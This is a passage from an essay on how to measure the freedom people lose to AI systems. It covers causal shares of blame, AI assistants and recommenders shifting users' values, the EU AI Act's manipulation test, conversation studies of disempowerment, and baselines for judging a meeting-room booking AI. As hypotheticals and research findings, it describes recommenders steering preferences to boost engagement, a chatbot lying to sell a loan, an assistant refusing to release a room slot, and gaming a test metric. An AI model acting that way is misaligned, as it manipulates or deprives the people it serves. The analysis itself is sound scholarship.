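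Owen might want compensation for the lost meeting, and the suppliers would then want to know how much each of them owes. An event is either necessary in a given set or not, so Braham and van Hees propose counting the sets in which each event was necessary and comparing the totals. On Saturday, each system was necessary in two of the three pairs, so each has a third of the causal contribution.

The count is more interesting when the systems have unequal power. Suppose the security system can lock the door alone, whereas the other two can do so only together, and all three object. Five sets of objections would be enough:

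| Set of objections that is enough to lock the door | Systems whose objection the set needs |
|---|---|
| Security | Security |
| Security and booking | Security |
| Security and heating | Security |
| Booking and heating | Booking, heating |
| All three | None |

The security system was necessary three times and the others once each, which gives shares of 60%, 20% and 20%. A stricter version of the NESS test allows only sets with no superfluous members. That leaves the first and fourth rows and gives each system a third, although the security system had far more power over the door. Braham and van Hees therefore prefer the looser version for measuring shares. Their measure generalises the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index of voting power, which is based on how often a voter is decisive.

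Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, deny that causation comes in degrees. They list several rival measures and find no good reason to prefer one. In a forest fire, for example, the oxygen was more nearly necessary than the lightning, because something else could have started the fire but nothing could have burned without oxygen. The lightning was more nearly sufficient, because forests always contain oxygen and rarely burn. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, defends the graded view and points out that much ordinary talk relies on it, as when people ask which of two factories contributed more to polluting a river.

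Baron and colleagues do not object to dividing blame, but they suggest basing the division on something else that varies, such as how much pollution each person caused. A locked door cannot be divided into shares like the pollution in a lake, but the three suppliers may differ in other ways. One may have ignored complaints for months, while another had no way of knowing that its objections could lock anyone out.

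An evaluator can also ask how each system affects Owen's chance of getting in, as estimated before Saturday. In *Measuring Specific Freedom* (2006), Braham measures a person's freedom to do something by the probability that others will not prevent it. Under the rule that two objections lock the door, Owen gets in if at most one of the three systems objects. If each objects one time in ten, independently of the others, that probability is 0.972. If the security system starts to object every time, he gets in only if neither of the others does, and the probability falls to 0.81. We can attribute that loss of 0.162 to the security system's new policy, even though its objection makes no difference on a Saturday when all three object. If all three object every time, the method can't attribute a loss to any one system's policy, because changing one policy would leave his chance at zero.

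### How far back to go

The NESS test counts even slight contributions as causes. In Schmidt's example Autumn Leaves, a wet leaf falls from a tree, bounces off a street lamp and lands under a man's foot. He slips, breaks his ankle and can't play tennis. The lamp was a necessary part of what happened, so on a purely causal account the people who put it up have made him unfree to play. Schmidt thinks their contribution is too slight for that. He adds that if such causes counted, we could rarely tell an unfreedom from a mere inability without knowing a lot about ancient history and climate change.

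AI systems have even more remote causes. Marta asked for a room, the management installed the assistant, and a developer trained it on text by millions of people. Suppose the assistant learned to prefer large rooms from a million remarks in that text, and any thousand of them would have been enough to produce the preference. Under the but-for test, no single remark was a cause of Owen's exclusion, since the assistant would have learned the same preference without it. Under the NESS test, all million were causes, because each belongs to some set of a thousand that would not have been enough without it.

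Braham and van Hees avoid the problem by assuming that we already know which part of the chain is relevant. If Smith drove carelessly because his partner was bad-tempered at breakfast, they leave breakfast out. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, as Baron and colleagues report, holds that a cause counts for more the closer it is in time to its effect. That would make Marta's request on Wednesday more of a cause than anything the developer did the year before. But if an engineer wrote a rule in January that barred Owen from the building in December, the delay would not reduce the engineer's part.

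A more promising way to limit the chain is to ask whether a person's action made this kind of result more likely. The street lamp did not make broken ankles noticeably more likely, and it may have prevented some by lighting the pavement. Raising the probability isn't enough by itself. In an example from David Lewis, someone plants bombs on two aeroplanes and only one explodes. The other bomb also made a headline about an airline disaster more likely, but it did not cause the headline. The evaluator could therefore require that an action was an actual cause of the result and also made results like it more likely.

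The developer of Owen's assistant would meet both conditions if it trained the assistant to take the largest free room without checking the shared calendar, because in any busy office this will sometimes shut out someone who needs the room more. The management, which deployed the system, would meet them by fitting locks that open only for the person who made the booking. Marta's request made it a little more likely that a colleague would go without a room. The people who wrote the remarks about large rooms would not meet the conditions, since no single remark noticeably changed anyone's chances of getting a room.

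The architect who designed the large room is a different kind of cause. Without the architect, Owen could not have been locked out of the room, but he could not have used it either. Schmidt excludes a similar cause, a prisoner's birth, because it is a cause of both his unfreedom to leave and the freedom he would otherwise have had.

### Whether an AI can be the other agent

Tracing the causes back from the assistant leads to people, but this leaves open whether the assistant itself can make Owen unfree. For those who count only obstacles created by other persons, the answer depends on what kind of thing the assistant is. If it is a tool, like a padlock, the people who use it may have made Owen unfree. If it is more like the weather, Owen is unable to get in but not unfree, unless a person is responsible for the obstacle.

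The choice between these descriptions can also change our judgments about people. Suppose a caretaker bolts the door to keep Owen out at the same moment that the assistant locks it electronically. If the assistant is like the wind in Kramer's cave, the caretaker has not made Owen unfree, because Owen would have been locked out anyway. It would be absurd to excuse the caretaker because a machine installed by the management locked the same door. Kramer does not have to accept this result, since he counts indirect prevention by other people, and people put the assistant in charge of the lock.

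Brookes agrees with those who count every inability as an unfreedom, so for him Owen is unfree whether or not the assistant is an agent. He could still use the but-for and NESS tests to find out whether the assistant caused the inability, since both tests apply to any event, not just the acts of agents.

Those who reserve the word "unfree" for obstacles that agents create need a reason to treat agents as special. Huseynli remarks that one could just as well single out obstacles caused by apple trees, or by people named Cesare. His reason is that we can ask agents, unlike the wind, to answer for what they do, because their actions reflect their judgments about what matters.

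It is harder to say whether an AI assistant is answerable in Huseynli's sense. Owen can ask it why it took the large room, and it will produce an answer, but Huseynli counts someone as answerable only if praise and blame can be appropriate for them. If an AI met that condition, his argument would make it a source of unfreedom itself. Otherwise, his argument implies that Owen should put his question to the management and the developer.

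### Intention, causation and moral responsibility

The strictest test for attributing an obstacle to a person requires that the person intended to obstruct. Brookes retells Patrick Day's example of an employer who locks up and goes home, forgetting that his secretary is working late. The next morning he is mortified, and she forgives him. In a second version, he locks her in deliberately because he thinks she has been slacking, and she is furious. Day concludes that only the deliberate act violates her right to liberty.

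Huseynli replies that people resent unintended obstacles too. Someone injured by a careless fellow hunter may be angrier than a soldier shot on purpose by an enemy defending their own country.

If only human intentions count, almost no one in the office would have made a colleague unfree on an intention test, because people rarely set up an assistant to keep a particular colleague out. Attributing intentions to the assistant might not change much. Suppose it saw Owen's client on the calendar and took the room anyway. It would then have foreseen Owen's exclusion as a side effect, and many philosophers distinguish foreseeing an effect from intending it. Schmidt objects to the intention test with the case of a man who shoots down an aeroplane because he enjoys watching the flames. The passengers survive with serious disabilities, which he foresaw but did not want. On the intention test, he has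 not made them unfree to do what they can no longer do.

The test also misses results that many people produce together without anyone intending them. Hayek relied on this lack of intent to argue that a free market does not make people unfree by leaving them poor, although a single monopolist might. If every team had an assistant that booked the best room as early as possible, employees without an assistant might never find a room. Each booking would be deliberate, but nobody would have intended to leave those employees without a room.

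The moral-responsibility test, which Hindriks prefers because it also covers indifference, suits AI systems better. If Owen complains every week and the managers never look at the assistant's settings, they may bear him no ill will, but they are responsible for what continues to happen. Hindriks also rejects the argument that we need the intention test to explain why people cannot make themselves freer by changing their preferences.

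The moral-responsibility test has trouble with faults that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose an update causes the assistant to cancel the badge of everyone with a four-letter name, including Owen, although careful testing gave no hint of this. The assistant cannot be responsible, and the people involved took every reasonable care. Owen is unfree to enter on the causal test, because people's actions led to the cancelled badge, but on the moral-responsibility test he is merely unable to enter, as if snow had blocked the door. Writers on AI use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where an AI system does harm and nobody seems to be responsible. Santoni de Sio's *Human Freedom in the Age of AI* discusses such gaps together with meaningful human control.

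A supplier could then make fewer people unfree by building systems whose behaviour nobody could predict. One reply is that letting an unpredictable system control the doors is negligent. This is true in many cases, including most of those in which the supplier knew its tests were poor, but not when the supplier was careful.

Huseynli's idea of answerability allows us to say that the supplier made Owen unfree without blaming it. He holds that people are answerable for everything they do, even by accident, though they may have an excellent answer. Owen can ask the supplier to explain the cancelled badge, and "We tested it and could not have known" may be a complete defence. But the supplier is still the right party to ask, so on this view it made him unfree. However, the builders of the street lamp also acted, and could give the same defence for the broken ankle. Holding the careful supplier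 answerable but not the builders requires a further reason, such as the supplier's continuing control over the assistant or the fact that its product is designed to lock doors.

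## When the AI has changed what the person wants

Suppose the assistant leaves every room open to Owen, but whenever he plans to meet a client in person, it mentions how long the client's journey will take and how well the last video call went. After six months he no longer wants to meet clients face to face. He could still use the large room, which is free every Thursday at three, so the number of places he can reach has not fallen. His individual power has not fallen either, because that measure covers goals he might have as well as those he has.

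Someone who knew Owen before might still say that he is less free, relying on another idea of freedom, often called autonomy, in which people are free to the extent that they act on their own values. An AI can reduce someone's autonomy without closing off any of their options. To judge whether it has, an evaluator needs a baseline for values as well as for options. This could be the values Owen held before, those he would have developed without the assistant, or those he would endorse on reflection.

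### The contented prisoner

Using the values Owen has now would be simpler, but freedom cannot consist only in being able to do what one currently wants. If it did, Berlin's prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison, even though the door would still stop him if he changed his mind. This is known as the adaptation argument, and it holds whether the prisoner changed his own desires or the gaoler changed them for him.

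An AI that changes what people want is a problem for anyone who measures freedom by asking people how free they feel. In one proposal on an online forum, a superintelligent AI would maximise the sum of everyone's "freedom scores", numbers between 0 and 1 that people would report from time to time. The proposer reasons that we feel unfree when something stops us from doing what is both possible and desirable to us. The feeling would therefore sum up all our values, including those we could not list.

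Suppose Owen wants ten things, can do seven of them and reports a score of 0.7. The AI can raise his score to 1 by making the other three possible, or by getting him to stop wanting them. The proposer expects the AI to prefer the first way, since making a great taco should take less effort than making a mediocre one and persuading someone that it is great. That may be true of tacos, but providing a new meeting room takes far more effort than making a few remarks about video calls, and the same remarks can work on a thousand employees. The proposal also requires the AI to be honest, which would stop it from drugging people in secret. But honesty might not stop it from changing what Owen wants, because everything the assistant told him about journeys and calls could be true.

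The score can also fall when someone does Owen good. If he can do all seven things he wants, and a teacher interests him in three more that he can't yet do, his score drops from 1 to 0.7. A commenter added that when asked how free they feel, people may instead report how satisfied they are, and the proposer agreed that this was a problem.

Such reports are still useful evidence. If Owen says he feels unfree, an evaluator has a reason to look for an obstacle missing from the logs. If he says he feels free, she learns less, because people who have given up on their options may also say they feel free.

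The adaptation argument shows that a locked door limits people's freedom even when nobody wants to go through it. It doesn't show that a change in someone's desires is itself a loss of freedom, and Owen's options are still open to him. To find out whether he has lost autonomy, we have to judge the change by values other than the ones it produced.

### Whose values to use

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a person by a cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be good by one and bad by another. An AI with policy π influences the person's values over H steps if

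$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid \pi)\neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Here π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing, so the comparison applies the inaction baseline to a person's mind. It shows whether the AI changed someone, but not whether the change was bad, since a good teacher also changes people. To judge that, we have to choose a θ to judge it by.

In one example, Bob does not want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more of them. If we judge each step by the values Bob has at the time, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one +100. An AI that maximises the total will therefore convert him if it has at least three steps. If we use only his final values, converting him raises the total from the first step.

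#### The values held before

Values recorded before the AI arrived have the same advantage as a saved copy of the room calendar, because the AI can't alter them later. Every exposure is bad according to Bob's original values.

The disadvantage of using a person's old values as the baseline is that people often have good reasons to change. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even though he would have come to question them. An evaluator who used Charlie's old values would approve of this chatbot and criticise one that helped him.

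Judging by the person's old values can also favour a change the person will hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his AI assistant could motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he will dislike it, at −10 per step. By his old values, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there however unhappy he becomes.

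#### The values that would have developed anyway

Using the values a person would have developed without the AI as the baseline allows for Charlie's values to change as Charlie grows. It also separates the AI's influence from other causes. If Owen's clients had all moved abroad, he might have come to prefer video calls without any encouragement, and the assistant would not be responsible.

However, people's values can develop badly without an AI. Suppose Owen would have spent his evenings on a website that convinced him his clients were plotting against him, and that talking to the assistant kept him away from it. Judged by the values he would have had without the assistant, it has led him astray. Carroll and colleagues object more generally that using this baseline means giving up on AI that helps people develop better values than they otherwise would. The baseline also fails to protect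 the would-be poet, who would have kept his ambition if the assistant had left him alone.

#### The values endorsed on reflection

On reflection, Owen could reject what the website taught him, and Charlie could reject his old habits. But someone has to decide what counts as good reflection, and the person may never reflect that well.

We could instead ask the actual person, but the AI may already have changed what they want. In another of the 2024 examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, so it soothes her. Alice ends up eating badly, feeling no guilt and endorsing what the assistant did, though this outcome might have horrified her at the start.

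Before asking Alice, it would help to show her the record of how the assistant changed her mind. Owen might shrug at a list of the remarks about journeys, or he might be furious. His anger would be strong evidence against the assistant, while a shrug would be weaker evidence in its favour because he would be judging the record by the values in dispute.

#### Requiring agreement

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for an AI whose user's values can change. They found that each could either lead to undesirable influence or make the AI too cautious to be useful. One of the eight, their own proposal, avoids choosing among a person's possible values by requiring them all to agree:

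$$EU_\theta(\pi)\;\geq\; EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every } \theta$$

EU is the person's expected total reward, as judged by θ. The AI may follow a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of values the person could come to hold. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this condition, because every exposure is worse than inaction under his original values.

This is very restrictive as a rule for an AI, but an evaluator can use a similar test on her own verdict. If the change is bad by Owen's earlier values, by the values he would have developed and by his reflective values, she needn't choose among them. If these standards give different answers, she has to say which values her verdict relies on. She can't make that choice from the figures alone, because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a different story with exactly the same figures can make the influence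 look welcome. Bob's figures, for example, would also fit a man who expects to dislike opera and comes to love it.

### "Natural" shifts in recommender systems

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to calculate how people's preferences would have developed naturally. A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or other items a platform shows each user. Training it to keep users engaged over a long period can reward it for making their preferences easier to satisfy.

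Ideally, the researchers would have compared users of a recommender with people who could see and absorb all the available content and had full control over how their preferences developed. No such people exist, so they used a recommender that picks items at random and called the resulting changes natural preference shifts. They measured how far a trained recommender departs from these by

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^{\top}u_t - x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$$

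Here x_t is the item the user picks at step t, u_t is the user's preferences by then, and u_t^safe is the preferences used for comparison. The product of an item and a set of preferences gives the item's value to someone with those preferences. D is large if users like what they pick but would not have liked it with the comparison preferences. Besides natural preferences, the researchers tried using users' initial preferences for comparison, though the researchers considered this a very crude choice.

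The users were simulated. Their preferences were directions on a circle, starting near 130°. In two other regions of the circle users chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them by moving them there. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise it over the whole interaction. They also trained a long-term recommender whose objective gave equal weight to engagement as judged by current, initial and natural preferences. These are the average totals over 1,000 runs:

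| Preferences used to judge the items | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term, with all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender did best when judged by users' current preferences, because it had shifted those preferences toward ones that were easy to satisfy. Its choices had negative value when judged by the preferences users would have had with random recommendations. The modified version did much better in the last two rows, as expected, because the researchers trained it on those scores. The more informative result is that the change reduced engagement by only about 30%.

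The weakest part of the method is its use of a random recommender as the baseline, because random recommendations also influence people. In the simulation, they moved users towards the region opposite the one the trained systems favoured. Their effect on real people would depend on the platform's catalogue. If half the videos promoted conspiracy theories, so would about half of a random feed, and the resulting beliefs would count as natural. Without the platform, those people might have been reading a newspaper or talking to friends.

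Real users' preferences can't be observed directly, which would add another difficulty. When the researchers estimated preferences from simulated users' choices, the long-term recommender's score by natural preferences was 2.05 instead of −1.09. The estimates still ranked the modified recommender above the ordinary one on the three scores combined. Carroll and colleagues also note that they designed the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from manipulation, which may not be true of every real platform.

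The 2024 paper replaces the random recommender with a policy of doing nothing. The baseline then no longer depends on the catalogue, but it is unclear what a recommender that does nothing would show. The paper also warns against assuming that systems without long-term goals are safe. Clickbait increases engagement immediately, and only a system with longer-term goals will account for the resulting loss of trust.

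### What the AI Act means by "otherwise"

The European Union's AI Act applies a counterfactual test to people's decisions. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause them to take a decision they "would not have otherwise taken". The result must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, someone significant harm. The prohibition has been in force since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

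The article doesn't specify what "otherwise" refers to. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, suggest two possible baselines, the same AI without the technique or no AI at all, but don't specify which to use. For manipulation, the comparison is with what people would normally have decided without the technique. For deception, it is with what people would have done without exposure to the interaction with the AI or to the deceptive content.

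It often makes no difference whether the baseline is no chatbot or a chatbot that behaves well. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that leads users to exercise without rest or water, which risks heart attacks. They would not have done so under either baseline. But suppose a chatbot lies to Owen to sell him a ruinous loan that a broker was about to sell him anyway. He would still have signed without the chatbot, but an honest chatbot would have warned him off. So he has taken a decision he would not otherwise have taken if the baseline is an honest chatbot, but not if it is no chatbot.

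The article's wording favours removing only the technique, because the decision has to result from the impaired ability to decide. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, support this reading. Holistic AI's *Recital 29* states that common and legitimate commercial practices such as lawful advertising should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. Yet many people buy things they would not have bought without the advertisement. The law seems to compare Owen with someone who faces ordinary, lawful persuasion, which makes its baseline partly normative.

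The authorities also don't need to establish what Owen himself would have decided. Following consumer law, the Commission asks whether the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average individual in the targeted group. Authorities may consider a particular person where that test works badly, for instance because the AI tailors its manipulation to each user. The provider need not have intended the effect. But distortion does not count if it comes from outside causes that the provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as a user's depression over events in private life.

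This test does not fit a slow change of values well. When Owen turns down a meeting, he may know all the relevant facts and choose in line with what he now values. The guidelines mention influence on how people form values and opinions, so a hidden technique that changed his values could qualify. But it would have to lead to significant harm, and a preference for video calls is unlikely to. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains.

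### Evidence from real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for loss of autonomy in conversations between people and Anthropic's Claude models. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentic, or their actions conflict with their values. This definition has little to do with how many options someone has, and they contend that even a prisoner can be situationally empowered.

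The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person's authentic values were, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as when Claude confirmed a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development.

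They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then regretted it and said the words were not really theirs.

They found no case in which a user's value judgements had actually become distorted. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because their method depends on users showing, in the same conversation, that they recognise the harm. A user whose values had changed completely wouldn't regret the change. Owen, for example, would have thanked the assistant for its advice about video calls, so this method would have missed his case.

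User ratings show the same problem with self-report. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Approval was below average only where users' actions or value judgements seemed to have become distorted, and in those cases users often expressed regret.

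Training models to win approval could make this worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores a Claude model's answers during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to invite disempowering replies. Selecting the answers it scored highest changed the share of disempowering replies little.

### What the study compares

The study's "baseline" is the average approval rate across all the rated conversations, so the study compares some conversations with others. It has no comparison group of similar people who did not use Claude.

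This limits what we can infer from the percentages about Claude's effect. Someone who asked Claude to confirm that the neighbours were spying on him might otherwise have found a website that confirmed it, in which case Claude made less difference than the transcript suggests. In other conversations, Claude may have talked people out of a delusion that would have taken hold without it, and the rates do not account for those cases. The 0.076% is a good estimate of how often a worrying kind of conversation occurs, but not of how many people hold false beliefs because of Claude.

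In the rated conversations, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the people giving ratings may have changed over the year, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any one cause and recommend randomised trials.

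### Control groups as baselines

A randomised trial gives the assistant to some people by chance and uses the rest as a control group. In a large trial, the two groups are similar on average in everything else. The control group's values at the end therefore show how the other group's values would probably have developed without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues could only simulate that development.

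Suppose a company gives the assistant to 1,000 of its 2,000 employees. At the start, 60% of each group prefer to meet clients in person. Six months later, the figure is 40% among those with the assistant and 50% among those without it. Half of the 20-point fall among those with the assistant would have happened anyway, so we would overstate the assistant's effect if we compared their preferences only with those they had at the start.

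Trial designers choose the baseline by deciding what the control group gets. If the control group gets no assistant, the trial estimates the effect of having one. To apply the AI Act's test, the designers could give the control group the same assistant without the remarks about journeys. Trials could easily find that the assistant changes people's preferences but the remarks make no difference.

Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, and report that neither found clear long-term benefits for psychological health or well-being. A trial about autonomy would need a different measure, because people can feel as well as before while coming to want different things. It would need to record people's values at the start and ask them at the end whether they endorse any change once they know how it came about.

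Even a good trial wouldn't settle Owen's case. The ten points attributed to the assistant are a net result, like the hospital's tumour figures, and don't show which employees it influenced. To find out whether Owen was one of them, the evaluator would have to read his conversations and look for the point at which his reasons changed.

Trials can also underestimate changes that spread from person to person. If half the office starts to prefer video calls, clients will expect them, and employees in the control group will get used to them too. The difference between the groups then shrinks, even though the assistant has changed more people. The company could reduce this problem by giving the assistant to whole offices chosen at random, but its clients would still deal with offices that have the assistant and offices that don't.

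## One case judged under each comparison

The baselines are easier to compare on a single set of numbers. The case below is invented. Yang and colleagues mention a similar one, in which a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms and the rest of the team find it harder to plan their work.

Ana's team shares one meeting room, and her manager has an AI that books it for him. Before the company switched the AI on, eight slots a week were open to Ana. Builders then closed the room for part of each week to repair the ceiling, which removed three of those slots and had nothing to do with the AI. The AI booked two of the remaining five, so three are open to her now. When she asked it to release a slot, it declined.

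A human secretary arranging the same meetings would have booked three slots. The office rules guarantee Ana a choice of at least four slots a week, even during repairs. If neither the AI nor a secretary had booked the room, the manager would have met people in his own office.

Ana's loss is the number of slots she would have in the baseline minus the three she has now:

| Baseline | Slots in the baseline | Slots now | Ana's loss | Fact that produces the figure |
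|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 8 | 3 | 5 | The builders' three slots count as well as the AI's two |
| Inaction | 5 | 3 | 2 | The AI made two bookings |
| Stepwise inaction, for the refusal | 3 | 3 | 0 | The AI already held both slots when Ana asked |
| Reference policy (the secretary) | 2 | 3 | −1 | The secretary would have booked one slot more than the AI |
| Normative (the office rules) | 4 | 3 | 1 | The rules promise four of the five slots the builders left |

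### Why the figures differ

The repairs make the pre-deployment figure three higher than the inaction figure. When the builders finish, Ana will have six slots. Her loss since deployment will then drop from five to two without any change in what the AI does, while the inaction figure will stay at two.

The stepwise figure is zero because the refusal left the AI's bookings unchanged, as the no-op would have. The two earlier bookings had each removed one slot.

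The secretary's row shows a gain, which some definitions of harm would leave out. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* defines harm so that it can't fall below zero, so the row would show zero under that definition instead of minus one.

The last row depends on what the office promised. If management changed the rules to promise three slots, that row would show no loss for Ana, but she would still have only three slots.

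The size of Ana's loss also depends on the measure. If she needs one slot and can count on getting any that is open, her loss in bits of individual power is log₂(5/3), or about 0.74, by the inaction baseline and about −0.58 by comparison with the secretary. The signs and the order of the rows stay the same, because this measure rises with every extra slot.

But suppose Ana's client can come only on Thursday at three, and the AI took that slot, which the secretary would have left free. Ana has one more slot than the secretary would have left her, but not the one she needs. By the same baseline, she is freer overall but unfree to see her client in the room.

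### Training a system

A training penalty has to discourage particular actions without giving the AI a reason to do something strange. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline for this purpose. With that baseline, Ana's AI would receive a penalty for one slot each time it made a booking, so it would have a reason to put a meeting in the manager's own office when the office would work just as well.

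Its designers would have to reward it separately for releasing slots that the manager no longer needs. They should also check that an idle AI would be harmless. Lindner and colleagues warn that this is not always true, but it is true here because the room stays open unless someone books it.

### Auditing a deployment

An auditor who wants to know what the AI has taken from Ana since it arrived should use the inaction baseline. Wainwright and Eckersley make a similar distinction between testing and training. At the end of a test, when a full simulation is worth the computing time, they score an AI against inaction from the start. They accept that other baselines may suit training better.

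They also warn against training an AI on the measure later used to test it, since it may learn to pass the test without becoming safer in general. For example, an AI trained to leave Ana many open slots might meet that target with slots at seven in the morning.

Governments face the same problem when they assess regulations. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) defines the baseline in its guidelines for economic analysis as the best assessment of how the world would evolve without the regulation. Analysts project present conditions forward, including changes the regulation would not cause. By that method, Ana's baseline includes the repairs, so it is five slots, not eight.

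This is harder to do after the event. The EPA reports that retrospective studies of its regulations are fairly rare and have struggled to find a reasonable counterfactual. It suggests, as one approach, comparing regulated firms to similar facilities that remained unregulated. Ana's auditor could look for a team with the same builders in its meeting room but no AI.

The auditor should also say what "no AI" means. If the company would have hired the secretary instead, buying the AI left Ana one slot better off, even though the AI's bookings took two slots from her.

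If the company is deciding whether to switch the AI off, it needs a forward-looking comparison. Naiff and Goel describe a future inaction baseline, in which the AI stops acting from now on. If Ana's AI stopped tonight, this week's two bookings would stand, and she would notice no difference until next week. She would then have five slots instead of three, unless a secretary took over.

### Choosing between products

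A buyer wants to know how Ana would do with each of the things the company could buy. The choice of baseline often makes no difference to that. If b is the number of slots in any baseline, Ana loses b − 3 with the AI and b − 2 with the secretary, and

$$(b-3)-(b-2)=-1$$

The AI comes out one slot ahead whatever b is, as long as the buyer uses the same baseline for both and counts gains as well as losses. If b is 2 and only losses count, both score zero.

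Yang and colleagues ran this kind of comparison in their gridworlds. They trained one assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help achieve it, then measured both against the same random assistant. When the assistants could move any box and freeze the bystander, the empowerment assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% of layouts and the goal-inferring assistant did so in 96%. When the assistants had to move around the grid themselves, the difference was not significant.

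Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes him to get rid of it. Their result is good evidence that two assistants with the same abilities can differ greatly in what they take from other people. But the percentages count every layout with any loss, so the baseline does not cancel out as it does in Ana's case. A different baseline could change the size of the gap.

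### Assigning blame

Two examples in Richens and colleagues show why blame needs a normative baseline. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if untreated, and a treatment would save 60% of those who would otherwise die. In one, clinical guidelines require a doctor to give the treatment, but the doctor doesn't, and the patient dies. In the other, a passer-by with no duty of care doesn't treat the patient, who also dies.

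We naturally compare the doctor's conduct with giving the treatment, so there is a 60% chance that the patient would have lived. For the passer-by, the default is not to treat, so the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues say that the passer-by has failed to benefit the patient, and that this failure may also be wrong.

In Ana's case, the rules allowed the AI to take one slot after the repairs, and it took two. She can complain of a breach for one slot, even though she lost two to the bookings.

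Which action broke the rules depends on the order of events. If the repairs came first, it was the AI's second booking, which left Ana with three slots. If the AI had made both bookings before the repairs, she would still have had six slots, and neither booking would have broken the rules. Once the builders had closed the room for three more slots, the AI should have released one of its own. Its refusal to do so would then be the breach, and the stepwise baseline shows no loss from that refusal.

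Many offices have customs instead of written rules. Beckers and colleagues think it plausible that a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. They offer no general rule for choosing a default and say that anyone who alleges harm has to justify the one they use. Ana would have a case if managers had left the team four slots for years, but a weaker one if the room had always been first come, first served.

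An evaluator assigning blame should also look at the inaction figure. If the builders had closed five slots and the AI had booked none, Ana would still have three slots and the same shortfall under the rules. But the AI would have taken nothing from her, so she should complain to whoever scheduled the repairs, unless finding her another room was part of the AI's job.

### Awarding a remedy

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a remedy should restore the situation before the wrong or create the one that would exist without it. The International Law Commission (1993), a United Nations body, discussed both in a draft commentary on what states owe each other after breaking international law. It defined restitution as restoring the situation before the wrongful act, partly because lawyers can establish that situation without working out what would otherwise have happened. Compensation can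 then cover losses in the meantime, so that the injured state receives full reparation.

Restoring the past in this sense means returning Ana to her position just before the second booking, not to the day the company switched the AI on. She had four slots just before that booking, so the AI should release one. To give her back all eight, the company would have to let her use a room full of builders. The International Law Commission does not require restitution that is materially impossible or out of all proportion to its benefit.

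A later United Nations commentary advises that restitution for some breaches, such as the breach of a procedural duty, should not leave the injured state better off than if the obligation had been met. By the same reasoning, the AI should give Ana back only one of its two slots, because the rules promise her four. If three weeks have passed, she has also missed the use of three slots, and the company might compensate her for those.

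The remedy may depend on how other people reacted. Suppose a colleague saw what the AI had done and gave Ana his weekly slot in another room. Richens and colleagues discuss a similar complication in a drug trial, where patients who don't get the drug receive extra care. Researchers can calculate the drug's total benefit, with the extra care included in the comparison, or its direct benefit, with the effect of that care removed.

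Ana's direct loss from the bookings is two slots, and her total loss is one. Her total loss is the better guide to what she is still owed, which may be nothing, since she now has four slots. Her direct loss is the better guide to blame, because the colleague's kindness doesn't excuse the AI's second booking. The company might owe the colleague a slot.

### The case for one baseline

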